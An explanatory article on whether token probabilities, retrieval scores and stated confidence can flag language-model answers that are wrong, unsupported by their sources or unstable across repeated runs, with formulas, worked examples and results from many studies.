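# Can token confidence and retrieval scores reveal when a language model's answer is inconsistent?

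## What are token confidence, retrieval signals and consistency?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers use these models to answer questions, often pairing them with a search engine so that they can draw on documents as well as their training. Some answers contradict a document in the model's prompt, and some would change if the user asked again. These answers still read smoothly, so a reader can't detect either fault from the wording alone.

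Checking every answer by hand is slow and expensive. Two kinds of number are available for each answer with little extra computation: the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words, and the scores that the search engine computed while choosing documents. Whether these numbers are enough to identify faulty answers depends on what each one measures and what counts as a fault.

### Token probabilities

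A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and works with a fixed vocabulary of them. At each position in an answer it computes one raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P(t)=\frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}$$

Here $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The system picks a token, either the most likely one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next position. The probability of each token in the answer therefore depends on all the text before it, including the question and any documents in the prompt. Adding or removing a document can change the probability of the same answer.

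Token confidence is any score computed from the probabilities of the answer's own tokens. The most direct is the sequence probability. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, write it for an answer $r$ of $N$ tokens and a prompt $x$ as a product:

$$P(r\mid x)=\prod_{n=1}^{N}P(r^{n}\mid r^{<n},x)$$

$r^{<n}$ stands for the part of the answer before token $n$. A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has a sequence probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684.

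Sequence probability penalises length. An answer of twenty tokens, each with probability 0.95, has a sequence probability of about 0.36, even though its tokens were on average easier to predict than those of the three-token answer. The usual repair is to take the $N$th root, which gives the length-normalised probability, the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$P_{\ln}(r\mid x)=P(r\mid x)^{1/N}$$

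For the three-token answer this is the cube root of 0.684, or about 0.88. Perplexity is the inverse of that number. Equivalently, it is the exponential of the average negative log probability:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(r\mid x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln P(r^{n}\mid r^{<n},x)\Big)=\frac{1}{P_{\ln}(r\mid x)}$$

The three-token answer has a perplexity of about 1.13. A perplexity of 1 would mean that every token had a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 2 would mean that the tokens were on average as hard to predict as a coin toss. Perplexity is the reciprocal of the length-normalised probability, so both measures rank any set of answers by risk in the same order, and an experiment that tests how well one ranks answers also tests the other.

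Averaging can hide a single uncertain token. Suppose a sentence has twenty tokens, nineteen with probability 0.99 and one, the year of some event, with probability 0.2. The geometric mean is about 0.91, which makes the sentence look safer than the three-token answer at 0.88, even though the year was close to a guess. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, use the minimum token probability alongside the geometric mean. The minimum is 0.2 for the sentence and 0.8 for the short answer. Soudani and colleagues describe two other methods, MARS and TokenSAR, which weight each token by its contribution to the meaning, so a date can count for more than a word like "the".

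First-token probability is simpler still:

$$P_{\text{first}}=P(r^{1}\mid x)$$

First-token confidence is 0.9 in the worked example. It makes most sense for short answers, where the first token often determines the rest. When a model is asked for Australia's capital, for example, "berra" almost automatically follows "Can". The first token reveals much less if the answer opens with "The".

All of these scores look only at the tokens that ended up in the answer. Token entropy also takes in the alternatives at a given position:

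$$H=-\sum_{t}p(t)\ln p(t)$$

*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about the Bank of Canada and interest rates in which the next word is "raise" with probability 0.6, "cut" with 0.3 and "hold" with 0.1. The entropy is about 0.90. Three equally likely words would give 1.10, the maximum for three options, while probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 would give about 0.39. To score a whole answer, one can average the entropy over its positions or use only the first position.

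Whichever formula is used, token probabilities measure how likely a particular wording is. A model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.4, "It is Canberra" 0.35 and "The capital is Canberra" 0.25. All of its probability is then on the same capital, but no single answer has a sequence probability above 0.4. One way to address this is semantic entropy, which groups several sampled answers by meaning before measuring their spread.

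### The search step and its scores

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step finds passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's prompt. *AB-RAG* (Kamthan, 2026) describes in full a RAG system that fetches more passages when confidence in an answer is low.

The question first goes to two search methods. BM25 matches literal words. It scores a passage $d$ against a query $q$ by adding up a contribution from each query term:

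$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}w_t\,\frac{(1+k_1)\,n_t}{n_t+k_1\,\big(1+b\,(\ell-1)\big)}$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of times the term occurs in the passage, the weight $w_t$ is larger for rarer terms, and $\ell$ is the passage's length divided by the average passage length. The denominator limits the credit for repeating a word and corrects for passages longer than average. Kamthan uses the standard settings $k_1=1.5$ and $b=0.75$. The other method, dense retrieval, uses a neural network to turn the query and each passage into vectors $e(q)$ and $e(d)$ of length one. It then compares their directions:

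$$\mathrm{sim}(q,d)=e(q)\cdot e(d)$$

This cosine similarity can match a paraphrase that shares no words with the question.

The system next merges the two ranked lists by giving each passage a score of 1/(60 + rank) from each list and adding the two scores. A reranker, a slower model that reads the question and one passage together, then gives every passage on the merged shortlist a new relevance score. The system puts the best passages (initially five in Kamthan's system) into the prompt with the question, as the source for the language model's answer.

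This process produces several retrieval signals. Query-passage similarity is the BM25 or cosine score. The reranker score is a more careful estimate of relevance. The merged score is less useful as a signal because it depends only on ranks. A passage at the top of both lists always gets 2/61, whether it answers the question perfectly or is only the best of several poor matches.

The spread of scores measures how clearly the reranker separated the passages from one another. Kamthan rescales the reranker scores of the chosen passages so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, then takes their variance. The rescaling removes information about how high or low the scores were overall. Five passages with scores of 9, −10, −10, −10 and −10 have a spread of 0.16, and so do five with scores of −9, −10, −10, −10 and −10, though the second set may contain nothing relevant.

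Answer-passage similarity compares the answer $a$ with the combined evidence $E$, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$S=\frac{\cos\big(e(a),e(E)\big)+1}{2}$$

It is the only one of these signals that depends on the answer. The search step computes the others before the model writes its first token, so two opposite answers drawn from the same passages would have the same query-passage similarities, reranker scores and spread.

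### What "inconsistent" can mean

An answer can be inconsistent with its source. Soudani and colleagues distinguish three relations between a passage and an answer. The passage entails the answer if a human could infer from it that the answer is right, and contradicts the answer if a human could infer that it is wrong. If a human could infer neither, the two are independent. An answer is supported if the passage entails it and unsupported otherwise. For example, if a user asks for the name of Manchester United's stadium and the prompt contains a passage about Old Trafford, the answer "Wembley Stadium" contradicts its source.

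An answer can also be inconsistent with the same model's answers on other occasions. Pesaranghader and Li describe a model that gives a company's profit for the second quarter of 2024 as 3.7 billion dollars, then as 4.1 billion when the question is reworded. A stable answer keeps the same meaning when the question is repeated or reworded, even if the answer's phrasing varies.

Finally, a model can contradict itself within one text. A long report might give the profit as 3.7 billion dollars in its opening paragraph and later calculate the profit margin from a profit of 4.1 billion. This kind of inconsistency can occur without a source or a second run.

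These faults can occur separately, so a detector that catches one can miss another. A model given the Old Trafford passage might still answer "Wembley Stadium" twenty times out of twenty. That answer would be stable but unsupported. If a company has restated its accounts and the source contains both the old and the new profit figure, the model may alternate between them, so its answers are unstable even though the source supports each one.

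### Supported is not the same as correct

A source can itself be wrong. Suppose the search step returns a page whose author mistakenly gives Wembley Stadium as Manchester United's home ground.

| Stadium in the source | Model's answer | Supported? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old Trafford (true) | Old Trafford | Yes | Yes |
| Wembley Stadium (false) | Wembley Stadium | Yes | No |
| Wembley Stadium (false) | Old Trafford | No | Yes |
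| Wembley Stadium (false) | Anfield | No | No |

The third row is difficult for anyone building a detector, because an editor checking a summary against a document would want it flagged, while a user who only wants the name of the stadium would not.

Researchers do not always separate an answer's support from the source from its correctness. Soudani and colleagues assume that the source is trustworthy and factually correct, so they treat every supported answer as correct. One version of their test compares answers with a benchmark's reference answers, which measures correctness. Another uses a classifier to compare each answer with the source, but it counts "neutral" labels as entailment, so an answer with no basis in the passage can pass as supported. Researchers also define "hallucination" differently. Bouchard and Chauhan use it for any content that is not factual, whereas Pesaranghader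 and Li extend it to output that is semantically inconsistent or lacks support in the context. A success rate for "hallucination detection" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers decided which answers were hallucinations.

### AUROC and calibration

The usual measure of a detector's performance is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the detector ranks a random bad answer as riskier than a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank good answers as riskier than bad ones.

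Suppose three correct answers have confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and two incorrect ones have 0.92 and 0.60. There are six ways to pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. By confidence, the answer at 0.95 ranks above both incorrect answers, while those at 0.90 and 0.70 rank above only the one at 0.60. The correct answer ranks higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.67. Now suppose the incorrect answer at 0.92 faithfully repeated a false source, and the three correct answers also had support. If the researcher keeps the same confidences but labels the answers by support, only the answer at 0.60 is unsupported. Every other answer ranks above it, so the AUROC is 1.0.

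Calibration is a different property. A confidence score is well calibrated if, among answers with a confidence of 0.8, about 80% are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the shortfall. It sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

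Pesaranghader and Li give the example of a bin with a mean confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.75, a gap of 0.17. If that bin holds 60 of 100 answers, it adds 0.6 × 0.17 = 0.102 to the expected calibration error (ECE). If the other 40 answers fall in one bin with a mean confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.55, they add 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, and the ECE is about 0.12.

A score can be well calibrated but have a poor AUROC, or the reverse. Halving every confidence ruins good calibration but leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the answers stay in the same order. A system that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time has perfect calibration, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. Pesaranghader and Li recommend ECE for exposing models that are confidently wrong. ECE requires a batch of answers already checked for correctness,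 so it cannot flag a new answer as it arrives.

### What "alone" means

Single-run signals are the token confidence and retrieval signals from the run that produced the answer. Using them alone means having no second run and no other model to judge the text. The search step may still contain neural networks, such as the reranker, because they are already part of that run and do not judge the answer.

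The restriction excludes several popular methods. Semantic entropy requires sampling several answers. Asking a language model to grade the answer adds a judge, even if the grader is the model that wrote it. When a model's probabilities aren't available, Pesaranghader and Li mention the workaround of running the finished text through a separate open model and computing the entropy there, but they point out that this measures the second model's uncertainty, not the first's.

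Some published confidence scores also mix the two cases. Kamthan's certainty signal is token confidence only for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, where it is the arithmetic mean of the token probabilities. The interfaces he used for Llama-3.2-3B and Claude Haiku returned no token probabilities, so he sampled each answer three times and used the share of samples that agreed.

### Which commercial models expose token probabilities

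Token confidence is easy to compute when a model's operator can read the token probabilities. Bouchard and Chauhan note that it takes simple arithmetic on a single response and adds no delay or generation cost. In late 2026, however, these probabilities are unavailable for some of the strongest commercial models.

According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September as its most capable model, does not support log probabilities. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, states that developers can request log probabilities only with reasoning effort set to "none". Reasoning effort controls how much intermediate working a model does before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer the "none" option. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so token probabilities are available on those three with reasoning switched off. OpenAI's reference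 page *Create chat completion* gives a limit of the 20 most likely tokens at each position, so a developer can compute perplexity exactly but can only approximate entropy.

Software written for OpenAI's interface can call Anthropic's Claude models through a compatibility layer that Anthropic provides. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the request for log probabilities as "Ignored" and the response field for them as "Always empty". The page refers developers to Anthropic's native interface for several features the layer lacks, including citations and prompt caching, but not for log probabilities.

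The evidence for Google's Gemini is weaker than reference documentation. Google added log probabilities to Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). A later reply to J_Kvt's question on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, describes their absence from the 3.X models as intended behaviour.

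Researchers can compute token-based scores only when they have access to a model's token probabilities. Bouchard and Chauhan tested two commercial models, gpt-3.5-16k-turbo and gemini-1.0-pro, but could compute these scores only for the Gemini model because their access to the GPT model did not include token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the full probability distribution at every position, and most detailed measurements of token confidence come from such models, typically with about 4 to 14 billion parameters.

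## How well does confidence predict a correct answer when there is no source?

Token confidence is easiest to test on closed-book questions, which a model answers from its training alone. There is no source to contradict, so researchers grade each answer only on whether it is correct. On short factual questions, token confidence often predicts correctness well, especially given how little compute it takes.

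### The first token

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, measured how widely a model's probabilities spread as it begins its answer. Their score needs one greedy run, in which the system picks the most likely token at every position. They skip punctuation and openings such as "Answer:", take the 100 most likely tokens at the first position with real content, and rescale those probabilities to add up to one. The entropy $H$ of this distribution gives the first-token confidence:

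$$\varphi_{\text{first}}=1-\frac{H}{\ln 100}$$

The Bank of Canada example has an entropy of 0.90, which gives a score of about 0.80. Even three equally likely tokens would score 0.76, because the scale reaches zero only when all 100 tokens are equally likely. The score is meant for ranking answers by risk, and 0.80 doesn't mean an 80% chance that the answer is correct.

Gabriel and Wang asked three open models 1,000 questions from each of two factual datasets, PopQA and TriviaQA, and had a larger model grade the answers. They compared first-token confidence with semantic agreement and stated confidence. To measure semantic agreement, they sampled ten more answers to each question and computed the share that had the same meaning as the original. For stated confidence, they asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

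| Questions | Model | First-token confidence | Semantic agreement | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.887 | 0.874 | 0.632 |
| PopQA | Mistral-7B | 0.842 | 0.775 | 0.701 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.895 | 0.867 | 0.782 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.794 | 0.778 | 0.614 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | 0.727 | 0.724 | 0.696 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.772 | 0.741 | 0.774 |
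| Mean | | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.700 |

First-token confidence had a statistically significant advantage over semantic agreement in only three of the six rows, so Gabriel and Wang describe the two as roughly equal. However, semantic agreement takes eleven runs and a second model to compare meanings, while first-token confidence takes one run. Combining the two raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average, so on these questions the ten extra answers added little information beyond first-token confidence.

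An AUROC of 0.82 still leaves many errors undetected. When a right answer is paired with a wrong one, the wrong one looks safer 18% of the time. Gabriel and Wang warn that their score will not reliably detect false answers that the model considers highly probable. They did not test long answers or answers based on retrieved documents.

### Entropy across the whole answer

A score based on the first token ignores everything that follows, which matters more in longer answers. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, use the entropy at every position. Their Calibrated Entropy Score (CES) starts from a batch of answers that a judge has already cleared of hallucinations. Pooling the tokens of those answers gives a reference curve $F_0(z)$, the share of tokens with an entropy of $z$ or less. For a new answer with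 mean token entropy $\bar h$ and maximum $h_{\max}$, the score combines two readings from the curve:

$$\mathrm{CES}=\sqrt{F_0(\bar h)\cdot F_0(h_{\max})}$$

Suppose an answer has four tokens with an entropy of 0.1 and one with 1.6. The mean is 0.4 and the maximum is 1.6. If 70% of the reference tokens have an entropy of 0.4 or less and 98% have 1.6 or less, the CES is √(0.70 × 0.98), or about 0.83. Higher scores mean more risk. Like the minimum token probability, the maximum entropy is sensitive to a single uncertain token.

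Villani and colleagues tested ten models on eight benchmarks, with 500 answers for each of the 80 combinations. Even after they removed the difference in mean entropy, the distributions for hallucinated and sound answers differed in shape in every combination. But using this difference improved detection very little. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CES had an average AUROC of 0.664 over the eight benchmarks, against 0.660 for plain perplexity. For GPT-4o-mini, the averages were 0.677 and 0.674. CES did not beat perplexity by more than 0.021 on any benchmark for either model. The AUROCs for CES may also be slightly too high, because the same 500 answers were used to build the reference curve and to test the score.

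Three of the benchmarks (CoQA, SQuAD and DROP) test reading comprehension, so the averages are not purely closed-book. Results on the closed-book benchmarks vary widely. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, perplexity scored 0.727 on TriviaQA but only 0.574 on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. For GPT-4o-mini, it scored lower on TriviaQA (0.622) than on NQ-Open (0.696). A good result for one model on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence about a different combination of model and benchmark.

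### Questions that invite a false answer

The type of question can matter more than the choice of confidence formula. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2025) scored answers to TriviaQA and TruthfulQA questions by mean log-probability, which gives the same ranking as perplexity. TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that can lead a model to repeat common human misconceptions.

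They also trained hidden-state probes, which are small classifiers that predict whether an answer is correct from the vectors the model computes internally while writing it. Training a probe requires access to the model's internals and a set of graded answers, so it uses more information than token confidence. The table compares the AUROC of mean log-probability with that of a probe on the answer's final token.

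| Model | Log-probability, TruthfulQA | Probe, TruthfulQA | Log-probability, TriviaQA | Probe, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar1-9b | 0.597 | 0.706 | 0.774 | 0.739 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.591 | 0.794 | 0.774 | 0.812 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.545 | 0.728 | 0.806 | 0.810 |

On TriviaQA, log-probability did about as well as the probe. On TruthfulQA, it was not much better than guessing, and the probe's AUROC was 0.11 to 0.20 higher. Across all of Zhou and colleagues' probe designs, AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.79 on TruthfulQA and from 0.74 to 0.82 on TriviaQA. The models' internal vectors therefore contained information about correctness that was missing from the average probability of the answer's tokens.

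A likely explanation is that the two benchmarks produce different kinds of error. A model that has never learned who won a minor boxing title has several plausible names to choose from, so it spreads its probability across them. A popular misconception appears many times in the training text, so the model gives the false answer a high probability. Zhou and colleagues found in a separate experiment that misleading text in the prompt can have a similar effect.

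The one exception in their table is LogTokU, a score computed from the raw logits, which reached 0.790 on TruthfulQA for Gemma3-12B. It reached only 0.541 on TruthfulQA for Fanar1-9b and 0.611 on TriviaQA for Gemma3-12B, so a developer could not have relied on it without testing it on their own model and questions.

### Why a correct answer can have a low probability

Token confidence can also fail in the opposite direction, by making a good answer look doubtful. Several wordings of one answer compete for the same probability, as with the three ways of naming Canberra. The probability of a meaning $k$ is the sum over all the wordings $z$ that express it:

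$$P(k\mid x)=\sum_{z\in k}P(z\mid x)$$

A single run shows the probability of only one of the ways a model could word a claim. In *RELIC*, Cheng, Sachan and colleagues (2024) watched five people check text from a language model in an interface that displayed token probabilities. The four who consulted the probabilities all said these weren't enough to judge the model's confidence in a claim. One pointed out that a low probability might reflect only a choice between "footballer" and "football player".

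Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem, because each option has a one-token label such as "B". In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that their largest models, of up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated in this format, even on TruthfulQA. They didn't expect good calibration without visible options, since the probability would be split between answers such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Calibration and AUROC measure different things, so this finding doesn't contradict the low AUROCs that Zhou and colleagues measured on written answers. It does show that a poor result on TruthfulQA depends partly on the question format.

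The prompt also affects the probability of a wording. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took short answers from five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and recomputed the probability of each answer after different prompts. The prompt that originally produced the answers asked for a best guess and the chance that it was right. The length-normalised probability averaged 0.732 after that prompt and 0.149 after the question alone.

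The order of the answers changed too, with an AUROC of 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt. Most of the improvement came from telling the model to give only a short guess, which alone raised the AUROC to about 0.72. After a plain question, a chat model may well be more likely to begin a full sentence, so a bare name gets a low probability whether it is right or wrong. Kim and Kang conclude that a model scoring its own answers should use the probabilities from the prompt that produced them. A threshold chosen under one prompt may not work under another.

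### What later training does to calibration

A base model is a model pretrained to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Developers usually then train it further to follow instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict example responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards responses that people prefer. This later training can make the model's probabilities match its accuracy less closely.

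Kadavath and colleagues worked mainly with base models but looked briefly at versions trained with RLHF. These models seemed miscalibrated at first, but adjusting their temperature (dividing all the logits by one suitable constant before the softmax) made these models fairly well calibrated on several tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that post-training improved GPT-4's factuality. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the same report as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves. The 2026 paper adds that most benchmarks give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so guessing is the better strategy.

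Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation of why pretraining produces calibration in the first place. Its loss function is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the text that actually follows. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives 0.7 to answers that are right only 60% of the time. The average loss is

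$$-0.6\ln 0.7-0.4\ln 0.3\approx 0.696$$

Lowering the 0.7 to 0.6 would reduce the loss to about 0.673, the lowest possible value. A model that can easily learn this correction should therefore make it during pretraining.

A reward for correct answers instead favours complete certainty. If the model gives its preferred answer 60% of the time and that answer is right 60% of the time, the expected reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Always giving the preferred answer raises the expected reward to 0.60, even though that answer is wrong 40% of the time.

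To test their account, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 responses per question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the largest group's share of the responses with how often its answer was correct. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and mathematics questions. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size, but many instruction-tuned models were overconfident.

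Comparing three versions of Mistral-7B helps separate the effects of different training methods. The base model and the supervised fine-tuned version were better calibrated than a third version also trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, which fits the explanation.

Written reasoning also disrupted calibration. On mathematics questions, base models were calibrated when they answered immediately but underconfident when they worked through the problem first. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the models being unable to predict their final answers before doing the working. Calibration results from direct answers therefore may not apply to reasoning models.

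Newer experiments show that further training can worsen or improve calibration. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers raised Qwen3-8B's calibration error on competition mathematics problems from 0.312 to 0.362. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), fine-tuning designed to improve calibration raised the AUROC of a confidence score from 0.836 to 0.877. That score was computed from the probabilities of the digits in the model's stated confidence.

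However, first-token confidence can still rank a model's answers fairly well after instruction tuning, as it did for all three models that Gabriel and Wang tested.

### Confidence stated in words

When token probabilities are unavailable, a developer can prompt the model for a confidence estimate. That estimate is also generated text, so a figure such as 95% may not match the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

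*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared stated confidence with token confidence on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark with ten options per question. The study focused mainly on five instruction-tuned models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters and varied the wording of the prompts. The models answered 16% to 29% of the questions correctly. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above their token confidence on the same questions.

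For Llama-3.2-3B, the calibration error was 0.625 for stated confidence and 0.085 for token confidence. For Gemma-3-4B, however, token confidence had an error of 0.497. On four easier benchmarks, neither measure was consistently better. With one prompt wording, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence number for fewer than 1% of items on two of the benchmarks.

Recalibration can partly correct this kind of overconfidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence from four models had calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.27. Fitting a curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy cut the error to 0.032 or less. But stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the calibrated confidence score in the same experiment, and recalibration does not close that gap.

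### Whether the text gives errors away

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited Apple's on-device model of about 3 billion parameters, which is available to app developers. On factual questions, its stated confidence averaged 98.8% and was almost always 99%, which left very little basis for ranking its answers. The AUROC was 0.471. In separate tests with free-form answers, the AUROC was 0.529 on TriviaQA and 0.519 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

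Pandey and colleagues then asked whether a reader could spot the errors from the text itself. They measured 15 visible features, including length, readability, hedging words and specific detail, in 3,019 short answers with a stated confidence of at least 80%. Two classifiers that combined all the features reached AUROCs of 0.548 and 0.566. Hedging did not differ meaningfully between right and wrong answers.

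The same analysis gave 0.542 for Gemma-3-4B, 0.591 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.641 for Ministral-3B. The audit describes the Apple model's errors as harder to detect than any other model's, although Gemma's figure is slightly lower. In all four models, tone and fluency were at best a weak guide to which confident answers were wrong. Response length helped on the mathematics problems (AUROC 0.680) but not on TriviaQA (0.513). Apple's interface doesn't expose token probabilities, so the audit leaves open whether token confidence would have caught these errors.

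### Why results for stated confidence disagree

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports much more favourable results for two newer models. DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 answered TriviaQA questions and stated their confidence in each answer. That confidence predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5.

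| Test | Models | Questions | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues | DeepSeek Flash; Claude Sonnet 5 | 99 from TriviaQA | 0.956; 0.937 | Not measured |
| Gabriel and Wang | Three with 7–8 billion parameters | PopQA and TriviaQA | 0.700 (mean) | 0.820 (mean) |
| Kim and Kang | Five with 7–9 billion parameters | Four benchmarks | 0.702 (mean) | 0.568 or 0.757, depending on the prompt |
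| Pandey and colleagues | Apple's model, about 3 billion parameters | TriviaQA; GSM8K | 0.529; 0.519 | Not available |

The models are the most obvious difference. The ones Meyer and colleagues tested answered more than 90% of the questions correctly and varied their stated confidence enough to rank the answers, whereas the Apple model nearly always gave the same confidence score. Stronger models may be better at judging their own answers, but no experiment in the table isolates that effect, because the prompts and grading methods also changed.

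The favourable result is also based on very few errors, nine for DeepSeek Flash and eight for Claude Sonnet 5. With nine errors, one wrong answer with higher confidence than every right answer would lower the AUROC by 0.11.

Regrading also improved the apparent calibration, because a correct, confident answer looks like overconfidence when it is marked wrong. Meyer and colleagues reread every answer that automatic matching had marked wrong, changed seven to correct and dropped one disputed question. They describe no similar check of answers marked correct, where a confident error could have gone unnoticed.

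Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different measures. Karmakar and Chatterjee's gap of 60 to 78 points measures calibration, while the AUROCs in the table measure ranking. The language of the questions also matters. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports that stated and token confidence had about the same calibration error in English on a multiple-choice benchmark, but in African languages the error was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token confidence. Stated confidence was worse at ranking the answers in both English and African languages.

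Whether stated or token confidence appears to predict correctness better can depend on the prompt used to compute the token probabilities, even when the models, answers and grades stay the same. Kim and Kang compared the two signals in 20 combinations of model and benchmark. In eight of them, the signal with the higher AUROC changed when they computed the token probabilities after the original prompt instead of the bare question. Earlier comparisons often used different prompts for this step, and some did not report which one they used.

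Stated confidence also often failed to distinguish correct answers from plausible wrong ones. When Kim and Kang gave the models ready-made answers to rate, the models were on average only 5.6 percentage points more confident in the correct answer than in another model's wrong answer to the same question. They gave both answers the same confidence in 46% of pairs and gave the wrong answer more in 22%.

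## Do confidence and stability across repeated answers go together?

For a short answer, a high sequence probability almost guarantees stability. If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.95, about 95 of every 100 samples from the same prompt will be exactly "Canberra", and some of the rest may express the same meaning in other words. But an answer can be stable without a high sequence probability, because the same meaning can have many wordings, each with a low probability. High confidence also doesn't guarantee stability when the score is an average over a long answer, or when the prompt changes. An answer can also be confident and stable but wrong.

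### Measuring stability

A stability test samples several answers to one question and groups them by meaning. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) treats two answers as equivalent if a classifier finds that each entails the other. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

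Suppose ten samples name Australia's capital as "Canberra" four times, "It is Canberra" three times and "Sydney" three times. Grouping by meaning gives one group of seven and one of three. The simplest measure is agreement, the share of samples in the largest group, which is 0.7. Semantic entropy uses the sizes $n_c$ of all the groups among $N$ samples:

$$H_{\text{sem}}=-\sum_{c}\frac{n_c}{N}\ln\frac{n_c}{N}=-0.7\ln 0.7-0.3\ln 0.3\approx 0.61$$

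Ten samples with one meaning would give an entropy of 0, and an even split between two meanings would give 0.69. Without the grouping step, the three wordings would count as three different answers and the entropy would be 1.09.

Published values are not always comparable. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) averages the groups' negative log probabilities without weighting by group size, which gives 0.78 for the same split.

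Stability also depends on the sampling temperature. A temperature of 0.5 squares the token probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. If two one-token answers have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the first then appears 94% of the time, and the chance that fifteen samples all give it is about 40%. At a temperature of 1, that chance is less than 4%.

Repeating the same prompt also cannot show whether the answer depends on the wording of the question. Bao and colleagues had a model rewrite each question in seven ways, for example as a dialogue or in Chinese, and counted how many of the 21 pairs of answers agreed. On one competition mathematics problem, Qwen3-8B answered the original version correctly. On the rewritten versions, it chose option E twice, chose option A three times and gave no readable answer twice. Only four pairs agreed, a consistency of 0.19.

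### Four combinations of confidence and stability

Two of the four cases below are real and come from Simhi and colleagues, who measure confidence as the probability of the answer's first token. The other two are worked examples.

| Token confidence | Repeated answers | Case | Confidence score | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Stable | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct says that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off "hydrogen gas" | 0.98 | 0.00 |
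| Low | Stable | Gemma-2-9B calls the number of different species in an area "species richness" | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| High | Unstable | A 20-token sentence contains a year that is one of five equally likely guesses | 0.91 | 1.61 |
| Low | Unstable | A model names one of four boxers, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.30 | 1.37 |

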